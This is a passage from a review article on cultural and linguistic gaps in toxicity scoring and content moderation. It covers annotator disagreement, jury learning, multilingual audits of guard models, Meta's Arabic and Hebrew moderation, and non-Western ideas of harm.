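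Annotators found no breach of the rules in 59.4% of the 4,480 judgements and opposed removal in 71.2%. The gap of about 12 percentage points suggests that annotators sometimes disagreed with the rules. None of the ten annotators saw a breach in 28% of the posts, and all ten saw one in only 10%.

Whether annotators agreed with Facebook depended heavily on the topic. They tended to agree about attacks on groups, including groups that many people in the region regard as enemies. Eight out of ten would have removed "God damn the Jews". They were much less willing to remove posts in support of Palestinian resistance, and none would have removed a prayer for Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. Facebook's rules prohibit praise for people involved in terrorism, so its moderators or software may have read the prayer as support for terrorism, while the annotators saw an ordinary way of speaking about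 the dead.

These percentages don't measure how often Facebook wrongly deletes Arabic posts, because users supplied the posts through a form that one of the researchers shared on Facebook during a campaign against the company. People who felt unfairly treated had more reason to respond, and 93% of respondents called Facebook "highly biased". The study also had no non-Arab annotators. Magdy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether Arab users in particular disagree with Facebook or users everywhere would.

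### How much does a person's country explain?

Differences between individuals are much larger than differences between countries. In the D3CODE ratings, individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variance, countries for 2.9% and regions for 0.7%. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found a similar pattern in eight datasets, including D3CODE and CREHate. They sorted raters into cultural zones based on an international survey of values and modelled the rating that person *i* gives item *j* as

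$$H_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{zone}(i)}+u_i+v_j+\epsilon_{ij}$$

Here *β*₀ is a baseline, *β* with the subscript "zone" is how much more harshly or leniently people in that zone rate overall, *u* is the person's own harshness, *v* is how bad the item is and *ε* is whatever remains. If culture matters, adding the zone should reduce the variation in *u*. Adding it reduced that variation by about 5% on average in the six datasets where it significantly improved the model. Cultural zones also helped predict ratings in six datasets after the researchers accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

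The zones made no significant difference in CREHate. This is compatible with what Lee and colleagues found, because the model tests whether some zones are harsher overall, and two countries can flag the same number of posts but choose different ones. The 5% could therefore understate the effect of culture, since a society that is strict about blasphemy but relaxed about swearing might look average.

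One measure in D3CODE avoids this problem by comparing people's judgments of the same comments. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people from the same region scored between 0.09 and 0.14, and people from different regions scored about 0.10. Sharing a region is therefore a very weak predictor of whether two people will agree on a particular comment.

Country is also a crude proxy for culture. Singapore has large Chinese, Malay and Indian communities, which CREHate combined into a single national label. D3CODE did not record caste, which could matter for Indian participants. Saakyan and colleagues used even broader zones, one of which includes both the Philippines and Guatemala.

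Even within one country, the differences between groups don't all go in the same direction. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the groups that posts targeted with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but they rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. Recruiting more annotators from a targeted group can therefore raise or lower the scores.

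### What a pooled vote hides

Differences that are small on average can still be large for a particular text. Suppose 70 people in country A and 30 in country B rate a remark, and 20% of the raters in A call it toxic, compared with 90% in B.

| | Raters | Votes for "toxic" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70 | 14 | 20% |
| Country B | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Together | 100 | 41 | 41% |

A majority vote labels the remark "not toxic", although nine out of ten raters in country B objected to it. Training on the share of raters who objected would instead give a target of 0.41, which is still below the usual thresholds and doesn't match the share in either country.

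The result also depends on whom the researchers happened to recruit. If a share *w* of the raters comes from country A, the pooled share is

$$0.2w+0.9(1-w)=0.9-0.7w$$

This exceeds 50% whenever *w* is below 4/7 (about 57%). With 50 raters from each country, the same opinions would give a pooled figure of 55% and the label "toxic".

Most real cases are less extreme than this example, but the problem isn't rare. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the items in the datasets they examined would probably be wrongly labelled safe if the raters didn't adequately represent different cultures. Several of those datasets deliberately included contentious material, so the share among everyday posts may be lower.

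It is often unclear whose opinions a system reflects. Perspective's scores correlated best with the majority votes of D3CODE's Latin American and Arab participants, although critics describe toxicity scores as Western. Davani and colleagues suggest this may be because many crowd workers live in the Global South. They also cite a 2023 study by Santy and others, which found that datasets and models for judging hate speech and social acceptability best matched the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. But according to Saakyan and colleagues, 97% of the raters in that study's hate speech data belonged to a single cultural zone, so the data provide little evidence about the rest of the world.

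The evidence of a Western tilt is stronger for language models. An early version of GPT-4 matched the American labels in CREHate 80.6% of the time and the Singaporean ones 74.7%. The gap remained when Lee and colleagues counted only posts on which all five of a country's annotators agreed, so noisy Singaporean labels can't fully explain it. Naming the country in the prompt made little difference. According to *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), models that read both images and text agreed most closely with annotators from the United States on Multi3Hate, a 2025 collection of memes in five languages.

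### Keeping the disagreement

The simplest remedy is to store a separate label for each group. In the example above, the remark would score 0.2 for country A and 0.9 for country B.

The DICES dataset keeps every individual rating of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had people in the United States and India rate 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. A second set has 350 conversations, all rated by each of another 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups. Anyone using the data can recompute the result for a different mix of raters.

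An in-house safety expert also labelled the 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority label in 34% of them. In 30%, the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. The experts write the guidelines for such ratings, so they may have been applying policies the crowd didn't know. But a dataset containing only the majority label would not have shown the disagreement.

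*Pluralis v0.1* also has three local raters judge separately whether a chatbot's answer is safe and whether it is culturally appropriate, two questions that a single score would merge. For example, recommending a clock as a gift is safe but inappropriate in Chinese cultures, because the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral. The dataset covers six places in Asia. A majority vote decides each label within a place, so the final labels still don't show where local people disagree.

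Separate labels exist only for texts that people have already rated, so a model has to predict how different people would rate new ones. In 2022, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran built a model to do this, with a shared core and a separate output for each annotator. Aroyo and colleagues report that it improved performance on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech.

Jury learning also lets the user choose whose predicted votes count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained their system on the survey by Kumar and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which participants rated 107,620 comments from 0 to 4. From the comment's text, an annotator's past ratings and the groups the annotator belongs to, it predicts the rating that person would give. A moderator then decides how to fill the 12 seats of a jury, for example with six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries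 *J* that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings *r̂* in each and takes the median of the averages:

$$\text{verdict}=\operatorname*{median}_{k=1,\dots,100}\left(\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i\in J_k}\hat r_i\right)$$

A model that predicts individual annotators' ratings was off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, for whom the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given people's groups but not their individual rating histories had an error of 0.81. Most of the gain therefore came from the individual histories, which fits the finding that people within a group differ a lot.

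Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from Discord, Reddit and similar sites to design juries. On average, the share of non-white members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators. The juries changed about 14% of the standard classifier's verdicts, mostly on comments that had divided the annotators. This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but the study had no independent standard for judging whether the new verdicts were better. The moderators chose jurors by race, gender and politics, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work across countries.

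### Sincere disagreement or carelessness?

Some raters click without reading, and keeping every rating means including theirs. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 American raters, including some who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. But someone who sincerely finds nothing unsafe would also give every conversation the same label. The researchers acknowledge that they still need better ways to distinguish honest disagreement from error.

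Carelessness does more damage when the groups are small. Suppose that each rater has a 10% chance of wrongly calling a harmless comment toxic. In a group of three, the chance that at least two do so is

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9)+(0.1)^3=0.028$$

With eight such groups, the chance that at least one wrongly calls a harmless comment toxic is 1 − 0.972⁸, or about 20%. A platform that removed whatever any group objected to would delete about a fifth of harmless comments, and the errors would look like cultural differences. With 30 people in each group, such errors would almost disappear.

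Carelessness probably does not explain all of this disagreement. Participants in D3CODE had to pass five test questions. The Arab annotators got 94% of their test posts right on average, and their disagreement with Facebook was concentrated on political posts. Careless mistakes would have been spread more evenly across topics.

### A platform still has to decide

However many opinions a platform stores about a post, it still has to decide whether to leave the post up. It could hide the remark in country B and leave it up in country A, weight the two scores by where the readers are, or have a person review the remark when the scores differ widely.

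Following local opinion isn't always fair. If most people in a country see nothing wrong with calling gay people diseased, a label based on their votes would leave gay users there unprotected. Davani and colleagues warn of this conflict between a society's values and its minorities' rights. They also say that even if a group is more likely to find things offensive, that doesn't by itself justify a different moderation policy for that group.

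Jury learning doesn't solve this either, because someone has to choose the jury, and a jury of racists would produce racist verdicts. Gordon and colleagues recommend that platforms publish the composition of their juries so that users can challenge it. They also worry that companies could use juries to avoid blame for their own decisions.

Moderators can't review every post, but software can help them choose which ones to check. Saakyan and colleagues found that language models were unreliable at imitating raters from different cultures, though models they had trained for the task could help identify items that would divide those raters. A platform could send such posts to reviewers from the countries concerned, but it would still need a rule for cases where those reviewers disagree.

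## What happens in languages the systems read poorly?

A toxicity classifier may not recognise the words in a comment it scores. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, found that Perspective gave "Motherfucker, let it go!" a toxicity score of 0.97, but only 0.10 when an equivalent Hindi word replaced the English insult. It also gave "You are a Tamilian!" a score of 0.74, compared with 0.17 for "You are a Californian!" A Tamil speaker could therefore have a harmless post flagged for naming their community and still receive Hindi abuse that the system failed to flag.

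Ghosh and colleagues picked these sentences as illustrations, but they also searched for such words systematically. They searched 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines for words that were unusually common in one country's high-scoring tweets. They then put each word in place of "person" in 33 sentences, from "I am going to the movies with a person" to "I hate person", and recorded how the score changed.

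In India, words such as "muslim", "hindu" and "feminist" raised the toxicity scores of harmless sentences. Local insults such as "presstitute", which is aimed at journalists, raised scores less than insults known worldwide. Twenty-five raters in India found the group of words containing "muslim" no more offensive than words that had hardly changed the scores, but they did find the group containing the local insults offensive. The results were less clear in Nigeria, where raters found the group containing "feminist" and "africans" slightly more offensive than the group that the researchers had expected to contain overlooked insults.

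Ghosh and colleagues also trained their own classifier on Jigsaw's public data and tried to remove the bias. Deleting comments that contained the affected words didn't help, nor did replacing the words with a blank. Retraining on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments for each word had almost no effect.

### German scores that are too high

The Hindi word may have been rare in Perspective's training data. Rarity is less likely to explain the high scores for German, which has far more digital text than most languages. Nogara and colleagues scored 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries and found a median toxicity score of 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, compared with 0.023 in the other eight.

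To test whether people in those three countries just write ruder tweets, the researchers machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about Covid-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German versions scored higher, with a median difference of 0.085. For Italian tweets and their English translations, the median difference was close to zero. Translation might have softened the German, so they also translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and got similar results. Even summaries of random Wikipedia articles scored higher in German than in English.

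A difference of 0.085 would not push a typical tweet over a threshold, but the gap was much wider for tweets with high German scores. At a threshold of 0.7, a site would have removed about ten times as many of the tweets in German as in English translation. Nogara and colleagues report a correlation of 0.9 between a tweet's German score and the gap, and conclude that the bias is worst at the top of the scale. Part of that correlation is automatic, because the gap is the German score minus the English one, so any error that raises the German score also raises the gap, but the difference in removals doesn't depend on the correlation.

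The cause is unknown. A few exact scores made up more than 10% of the German results, which suggests a fault inside the model. The researchers checked for a link to umlauts or particular words and found no evidence of one.

### When does a system make both errors?

Scoring a whole language too high is like lowering the threshold for that language, and scoring it too low is like raising the threshold. The first happened to AAE in the image-prompt filter NSFW-T.

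*Multilingual HateCheck* extends HateCheck to ten languages and shows how one model can make different errors in different languages. Native speakers with experience of hate speech research wrote its 36,582 short test cases. They adapted the English cases, for example by including lower-caste people among the targets in Hindi. The researchers trained a model on hate speech data in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese and tested it in all ten languages.

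This model was not trained on labelled hate speech in Arabic or Polish. In Arabic, it flagged 56% of neutral statements that mentioned a protected group and missed 23% of hateful cases containing slurs. In Polish, it flagged only 11% of the neutral statements but missed 49% of the hateful cases containing slurs. If used for moderation, it would have removed more harmless posts by Arabic speakers and given Polish speakers less protection from slurs.

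Lowering or raising the threshold for one language can correct a shift like this. It can't help if the model is unable to tell harmful texts from harmless ones in that language. Suppose that both kinds of text get the same spread of scores *S*. Then at any threshold *t*,

$$\text{false positive rate}+\text{miss rate}=P(S>t)+P(S\le t)=1$$

If a system can't tell harmful from harmless text in a language and flags 30% of the harmless texts, it will also flag 30% of the harmful ones and miss the other 70%. Changing the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so speakers of that language always face a high rate of at least one and can easily face high rates of both.

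### Five systems in eleven languages

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, published in October 2026, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston tested this ability on cases from HateCheck and its multilingual extension. The harmless cases were look-alikes of hate, such as counterspeech, negated hate, neutral mentions of a group and swearing for emphasis. The hateful cases were implicit hate, which demeaned a group without a slur, profanity or an open insult. Each language had 138 to 145 hateful cases and at least 882 harmless ones.

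The researchers tested five systems that anyone can download: a list of offensive words, which was the simplest, a toxicity classifier, and three guard models. Two of the guard models were versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The third was PolyGuard, with 7 billion, which its makers had trained for moderation in 17 languages, including all 11 in the test. The researchers ran the guard models on all the implicit hate but, in most languages, on only a random sample of about 418 look-alikes.

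The main measure was AUC, the probability that a random hateful case scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For comparison, the researchers took the labels of each native speaker who had checked the same cases and averaged that person's accuracy on hateful cases and on harmless cases. For yes-or-no labels, this average equals AUC.

The table shows results for the two larger guard models in three of the languages.

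| | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B: look-alikes flagged | 26.2% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B: implicit hate missed | 8.6% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B: AUC | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard: look-alikes flagged | 60.7% | 69.0% | 56.7% |
| PolyGuard: implicit hate missed | 0.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% |
| PolyGuard: AUC | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

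In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored reliably lower than the native speakers, by 6 to 55 percentage points. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the human standard was only 0.70 because annotators had labelled 55% of the look-alikes hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch.

The Hindi results are close to what the equation predicts for a system that can't tell the cases apart. Qwen3Guard's two error rates add up to 97.0% and PolyGuard's to 96.7%. PolyGuard missed far less of the hate than Qwen3Guard, mainly because it flagged far more content overall. In English, Qwen3Guard's error rates add up to only 34.8%.

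Larger models did much better in most languages. The average AUC across nine of the languages rose from 0.65 with the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 with the large one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. The gap between the best and worst language therefore grew by almost half.

The toxicity classifier's AUC was between 0.52 and 0.64 in every language, but its typical score for a harmless look-alike ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 in both languages, it missed 54% of the implicit hate in French and 25% in Portuguese, and flagged 42% of the look-alikes in French and 58% in Portuguese.

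The Hindi results also show why an audit has to count both false positives and missed hate. Hindi is often written in Latin letters online, as it is in the test cases, but the word list contained Hindi words only in Devanagari, the language's usual script. The list therefore flagged none of the Hindi cases, harmless or hateful. An audit that counted only false positives would have rated the list as perfect on Hindi. All three guard models also flagged fewer look-alikes in Hindi than in any other language.

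### How large a gap would chance produce?

Rankings of languages always have a bottom, even if a system treats every language equally well. Suppose that a system's true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages and researchers test it on 100 cases per language. The measured rate in each language will typically be off by about 3 percentage points, the standard error. The distance between the highest and lowest of ten such results averages about 3.08 standard errors, so the expected gap is

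$$3.08\times\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{100}}\approx 0.092$$

This matches the 9.2-point gap in the simulations in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. Quadrupling the cases to 400 per language halves the gap to 4.6 points, while comparing 20 languages with 100 cases each raises it to 11.1. If an article reports that a system has a 6% error rate in its best language and 15% in its worst, the difference might therefore be due entirely to chance.

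The usual way of computing a confidence interval, by resampling the data, doesn't solve this. The gap is the highest value minus the lowest, so it can never be negative, and in the simulations the interval never included zero when the true gap was zero. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston instead shuffle the results across languages many times and check how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one. They shuffle whole groups of cases that share a sentence template, because a system that misjudges one such case will probably misjudge the others. Each language has only about 20 templates for implicit hate, so chance produces large gaps.

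The large Qwen3Guard's gap in missed hate between English and Hindi was 68.6 points, far more than the 23.5 or so expected by chance. With Hindi excluded, the gap between English and Arabic was still 54.9 points, compared with 20.1 expected by chance.

The paper has weaker evidence for its claim that PolyGuard both over-flags and under-protects Arabic speakers the most (leaving Hindi aside for under-protection). PolyGuard made both errors often in Arabic, and the gap between languages in missed hate was larger than chance would explain. But its rates of flagging harmless look-alikes differed by only 12.3 points across all the languages, and chance alone would produce a difference of about 12.6. The evidence therefore doesn't show that PolyGuard over-flagged Arabic more than other languages.

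### A moderation company's test

All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, which sells software for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations. Sabadin founded and runs it, Harding is a co-founder and its chief scientist, and Kingston advises it. They disclose these ties. In their paper, they argue that systems should judge what a message does instead of which words it contains, a view that suits Tuteliq's products. They did not test those products, so their results show that five existing systems do badly, but not that Tuteliq's approach would do better.

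The guard models were also built for a different task, judging requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, and might reasonably treat a hateful statement differently from a harmful request. This mismatch could explain poor results overall, but it doesn't easily explain why the same models did much worse in Arabic and Hindi than in English.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports a similar gap in a test closer to such models' normal work, in which another guard model missed 22.2% of harmful chatbot responses in Hindi and 4.6% in English. The test used the same 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages, about 284 of them with harmful responses. Chance is unlikely to explain the 17.6-point gap. Even if the true miss rate were 22% in every language, chance would typically produce a gap of under nine points between the best and worst of the 17.

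The comparison in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* has other weaknesses. The look-alikes weren't matched one to one with the implicit hate, and the writers adapted the cases, so they differed between languages. The Arabic cases are in Egyptian Arabic, so the models might do better in standard Arabic. HateCheck has been public since 2021, and any of the learned systems may have been trained on it, which would inflate their results. The test also doesn't include any language with very little data, where performance could well be worse.

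### Why do systems read some languages poorly?

A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data for training models, no matter how many people speak it. Swahili and Tamil are both low-resource, though about 100 million people speak Swahili and 80 million speak Tamil. For *Think Outside the Data* (2025), Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 experts about moderation in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic (from North Africa) and Quechua (from the Andes). Most were native speakers of one of these languages. Some worked at universities or local start-ups, and others had worked for companies such as Meta and TikTok.

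Some of the problems they described start before a model learns anything about harm. Most language models first split text into sequences of letters that occur often in their training data. This works well for English, which has a lot of data and fairly simple word forms. But a single Quechua word can express what takes a whole sentence in English. "Rimanqakuma", meaning "they will definitely speak", consists of "rima-" (speak), "-nqa" (future) and "-kuma" (emphasis). A splitter trained on little Quechua may cut across these parts and leave the model with meaningless fragments. A Quechua linguist told the researchers that results improved significantly with a splitter that followed the language's grammar.

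Software that reduces words to their roots can make similar mistakes. A Tamil researcher described a word for nipples, often used in sexual harassment, that these tools wrongly reduce to a root meaning "sprout", so the model misses it.

Perspective's byte-reading model of 2022 avoids word-splitting, but Nogara and colleagues still found the German problem in scores from late 2022 and 2023.

Systems also misread text that mixes languages. Many people combine Tamil and English in one sentence and write both in Latin letters. Language identification tools may label these sentences as English or as a mixture of English and Kannada, a language related to Tamil. Researchers then waste time and money removing the wrong texts from their data, and tools built for pure Tamil work badly on what people actually write. The Hindi word in "let it go!" and the Hindi test cases in Latin script are examples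 of the same habit of writing.

One shortcut is to translate a text into English and score the translation. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that this can compete with other methods because English detectors are more mature. But translation can lose an insult or add one, especially in dialects and mixed languages. Experts in the interviews said that Google Translate handled an outdated form of Sheng, a Kenyan mixture of Swahili and English, better than its modern forms. They also criticised companies for relying on old Bible translations for Quechua, which contain little of the language people use to insult each other online.

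A model can learn false associations even from a large training set. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the report on an earlier guard model, warns that if a language or script appears mostly in harmful examples, the model may learn to treat it as a sign of danger, as early versions of Jigsaw's classifier did with the word "gay". HaloGuard's developers tried to prevent this by balancing harmful and harmless examples across 46 languages.

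Outsiders could collect better examples if they had access to posts, but platforms have been closing that access. X and Reddit have restricted the interfaces that researchers used, and Meta shut down CrowdTangle, its tool for studying public posts. TikTok offers access only to researchers in the United States and Europe. A Swahili researcher in Tanzania said this made it impossible to study how hate speech in Kenya had changed between the violent election of 2007 and the one in 2022. Some researchers have stopped studying online harm in their regions.

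Companies do have posts in these languages, and interviewees blamed them for spending too little on markets that earn them little. One industry employee said their company had Kenyan moderators label Swahili dialects they didn't understand. The Quechua linguist said Google had proposed that Quechua speakers volunteer to help. Shahid and colleagues trace this neglect to colonial rule, which suppressed many of these languages and left them with fewer written records, and argue that more data alone won't fix it.

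Interviews can reveal causes that error rates can't, but they don't measure how much each cause matters. The study didn't test, for instance, whether better word-splitting would prevent more errors than hiring moderators who speak the right dialect. Many interviewees also competed with large companies or depended on them for data, which may have influenced their accounts. The technical explanations are easier to check, and the results for Hindi in Latin script support the explanation about mixed languages and scripts.

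### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook

Several of these causes combined during the violence between Israel and the Palestinians in May 2021. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, later commissioned a human rights review from the consultancy BSR (2022). BSR examined internal data and individual cases, and interviewed staff and people affected.

BSR found that Meta wrongly removed content and missed violations in both Arabic and Hebrew. It wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic and appeared to miss more violations in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and moderators in the weeks before the crisis. Its software therefore flagged possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate, though Meta still missed some Arabic incitement against Israelis.

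The Arabic classifier was probably also less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Meta trained it on moderators' decisions, which probably included mistakes because posts in that dialect may not have reached moderators who understood it.

Language was one cause, and Meta's rules against praising dangerous organisations were another. The rules partly followed American terrorism lists, which focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim. Because Hamas governed Gaza, Palestinians were more likely to break these rules when they discussed politics, and the penalties were severe. BSR found no sign of deliberate bias but concluded that Meta's policies and practices had affected Palestinians and Arabic speakers differently. It had no data on how often speakers of each language actually broke the rules, so it couldn't say how many removals there should have been.

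Meta (2023) later reported that it had launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech and would add software to recognise Arabic dialects. In October 2024, 12 civil society groups complained in a joint letter, published as ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), that Meta was still removing too much content related to Palestine and failing to moderate hostile speech in Hebrew. The next month, Meta introduced a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect.

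Meta (2025) says it has fully implemented 16 of the review's 21 recommendations and will take no further action on four. One of the four was to track how often hate speech targets particular groups, which would have helped show whether Meta was missing more antisemitic or anti-Arab posts. Meta expects the dialect system to reduce errors, but its update gives no error rates for any dialect, before or after the change.

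## How do non-Western ideas of harm differ from what the score assumes?

Suppose someone asks a person with low vision, "Why don't you get better glasses?" To find out whether the question is hurtful, a researcher could have ten strangers vote on it, or could ask the person with low vision, who knows who asked and has probably heard the question before. Each method reflects an epistemology, an account of what counts as knowledge, who can have it and how people establish it. Researchers who count votes assume that strangers judge better because they have no stake in the answer, while those who ask the person assume that experience is the better guide.

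The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins drew a similar distinction between "book learning" and the wisdom people gain from experience. In *Algorithmic injustice*, Birhane (2021) uses this distinction to criticise data scientists who claim a neutral view of other people's lives. Collins is American, so the dispute also exists within the West.

People who rely on a toxicity score usually take four things for granted:

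- Harm lies in the text.
- An outsider who reads the text can see the harm.
- Harms differ in degree along a single scale.
- The remedy is to remove the text.

The last assumption comes from how people use the scores. They can use them without deleting comments, as *El País* did when it used Perspective's scores to warn commenters instead. Critics writing about Africa, Indigenous communities, India and Bangladesh reject different assumptions on this list for different reasons, and they don't share a single "non-Western view".

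### Harm to a relationship

Ubuntu is a sub-Saharan African philosophy and way of life. Birhane quotes John Mbiti's summary of it: "I am because we are, and since we are, therefore I am." On this view, people become persons through their relations with others. In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Sabelo Mhlambi argues that the harms of automated decision systems are at root violations of this relational personhood. Segun writes in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence* (2024) that nearly all versions of sub-Saharan ethics prize human dignity and community based on relationships.

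The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) argues that writers on AI often praise Ubuntu's values without showing how they would change a decision. Those values could change how a platform handles an insult. Suppose a man mocks his neighbour in a village's Facebook group and the post scores 0.8 for toxicity. A platform that applies a threshold deletes the post and closes the case. On a relational view of harm, most of the damage may remain, because the neighbour has lost standing among people who read the post and the two men still live side by side. An apology in the same group might do more good than deletion. If the two always joke this way, the post may have done no harm despite its high score.

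Birhane draws on Ubuntu, Black feminist thought and a school of cognitive science that treats knowing as something people do together, and concludes that the people an injustice hits hardest are best placed to recognise it. Birhane therefore argues that designers should start from those people's experience, and ask what a tool is for and who benefits before asking how to make its data more representative. The examples include pedestrian detection and medicine but not toxicity scores, and the article mainly offers criticism rather than solutions.

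### Ownership of a language

Some harms come from how language is collected rather than from what a message says. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) criticises developers for treating language simply as data. Indigenous communities may see their language as coming from the land or belonging to it, and some local ideas of ownership cover every use of a language. If so, an outsider who collects the language without permission wrongs the community, even if every sentence collected is friendly. A score based on the text of those sentences couldn't detect that harm, and deleting a post wouldn't undo it.

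Collecting more data, the usual remedy for poor accuracy in low-resource languages, could make a company's scores more accurate for speakers of an Indigenous language while wronging them. The Quechua linguist whom Shahid and colleagues interviewed wanted companies to build text collections with Quechua speakers, but feared that Google would appropriate their unpaid work.

Smart and colleagues don't measure how many communities hold these beliefs. They still think language technology could help preserve endangered languages if the communities take part on their own terms.

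### Caste in everyday words

Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, criticise research on fair AI for looking mostly for American forms of discrimination. They interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities, and identified caste and religion among the main grounds on which AI could treat Indians unfairly.

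They list "dhobi" and "pariah" among everyday slurs that are reportedly rampant online. "Dhobi" is also an ordinary word for someone who washes clothes for a living, and many English speakers use "pariah" for any outcast without knowing that it comes from the name of a Tamil caste. An annotator who knows nothing about caste may see no insult in either. Someone who does know may still see the harm in the text, so this example is stronger evidence against relying on ordinary outside readers than against judging harm from text.

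Hiring Indian staff doesn't guarantee that a company will recognize caste-related harms. Several interviewees described Indian AI engineers as mostly men from privileged castes and classes. One legal researcher said that Brahmins (members of the highest-ranked caste group) in Silicon Valley didn't question the social structure they grew up in, while their white colleagues didn't understand caste well enough to spot obvious harms.

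Sambasivan and colleagues also question the remedy. They contrast Western theories of fair distribution with the social justice of B. R. Ambedkar, who led the movement against caste, and with restorative justice, which aims to repair harm. Nearly all their interviewees mentioned reservations, the quotas India's constitution provides for marginalised groups. Quotas make sense for jobs and college places, but their equivalent for a toxicity score is unclear.

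The interviews covered AI in general, and many interviewees worked with marginalised communities without necessarily belonging to them. The researchers, all from Google, state that they come from privileged classes or castes.

### Facebook's rules in Bangladesh

Decolonial scholars argue that Western control over what counts as knowledge and proper conduct outlived the colonial empires. *Decolonizing Content Moderation* (Shahid and Vashistha, 2023) applies this idea to Facebook, based on interviews with 19 Bangladeshi users whom the platform had restricted for breaking its rules.

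One participant, Zahid, had a friend who was looking for status updates that would attract girls. Zahid replied, "Who will be attracted to a fat pig like you?" Facebook removed the comment as bullying and restricted his account for three days, although he said his friend was fine with the comment. Another participant helped run a group with 90,000 members that arranged help in medical emergencies. Facebook deleted the group because people asking for blood donors had posted phone numbers, which it treated as a breach of privacy. The deletion harmed patients by cutting them off from donors.

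A third participant, Shafiq, said that his grandmother might affectionately call a dark-skinned child a "black diamond", and asked how anyone could moderate her affection by Western standards. He has a point about her intention, but Sambasivan and colleagues note that dark skin can attract discrimination in India too, so such remarks could still do damage in South Asia even when they are affectionate.

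The interviews are better evidence of how moderation feels to people who have been punished than of what caused the errors. Facebook rarely explained its decisions, so participants had to guess why it had removed a post and whether software or a person had done it. Some cases had little to do with culture. One man lost a comment introducing himself as a science student, perhaps because a missing space after "3." made it look like a web address. Shahid and Vashistha also report that Western users have complained about unexplained removals and suspected that no human was involved.

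### Disabled people in India and the United States

In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) tested such differences more directly. They took 100 English social media comments from a public dataset, of which 85 were ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) and 15 were not. Two native speakers on the team helped translate all 100 into casual and formal Hindi. Disabled people, 130 in the United States and 45 in India, rated how toxic and how ableist the comments were and explained some of their ratings. Only the Indian participants rated the Hindi versions.

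Eight language models did the same task, rating each comment five times. Four came from American companies and four were Indian, including three built by further training Meta's Llama. The table shows mean ratings for the English comments, where 10 is the worst.

| | Ableist comments: ableism | Ableist comments: toxicity | Other comments: ableism |
|---|---|---|---|
| US participants | 6.47 | 6.55 | 1.12 |
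| Indian participants | 6.97 | 7.13 | 2.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.32 | 8.34 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 8.98 | 7.57 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.32 | 7.19 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.61 | 7.06 | 0.70 |
| Nanda | 7.04 | 6.69 | 2.29 |
| Gajendra | 6.98 | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Krutrim | 6.37 | 5.96 | 0.13 |
| Airavata | 4.01 | 3.69 | 1.18 |

All four American models rated the ableist comments as more ableist than either group of people did, but they rated the other 15 comments lower than Indian participants did. All four Indian models rated toxicity lower than Indian participants did. On ableism, however, Nanda and Gajendra matched the Indian average almost exactly, so Phutane and Vashistha's statement that all four Indian models underrated harm is true only of toxicity.

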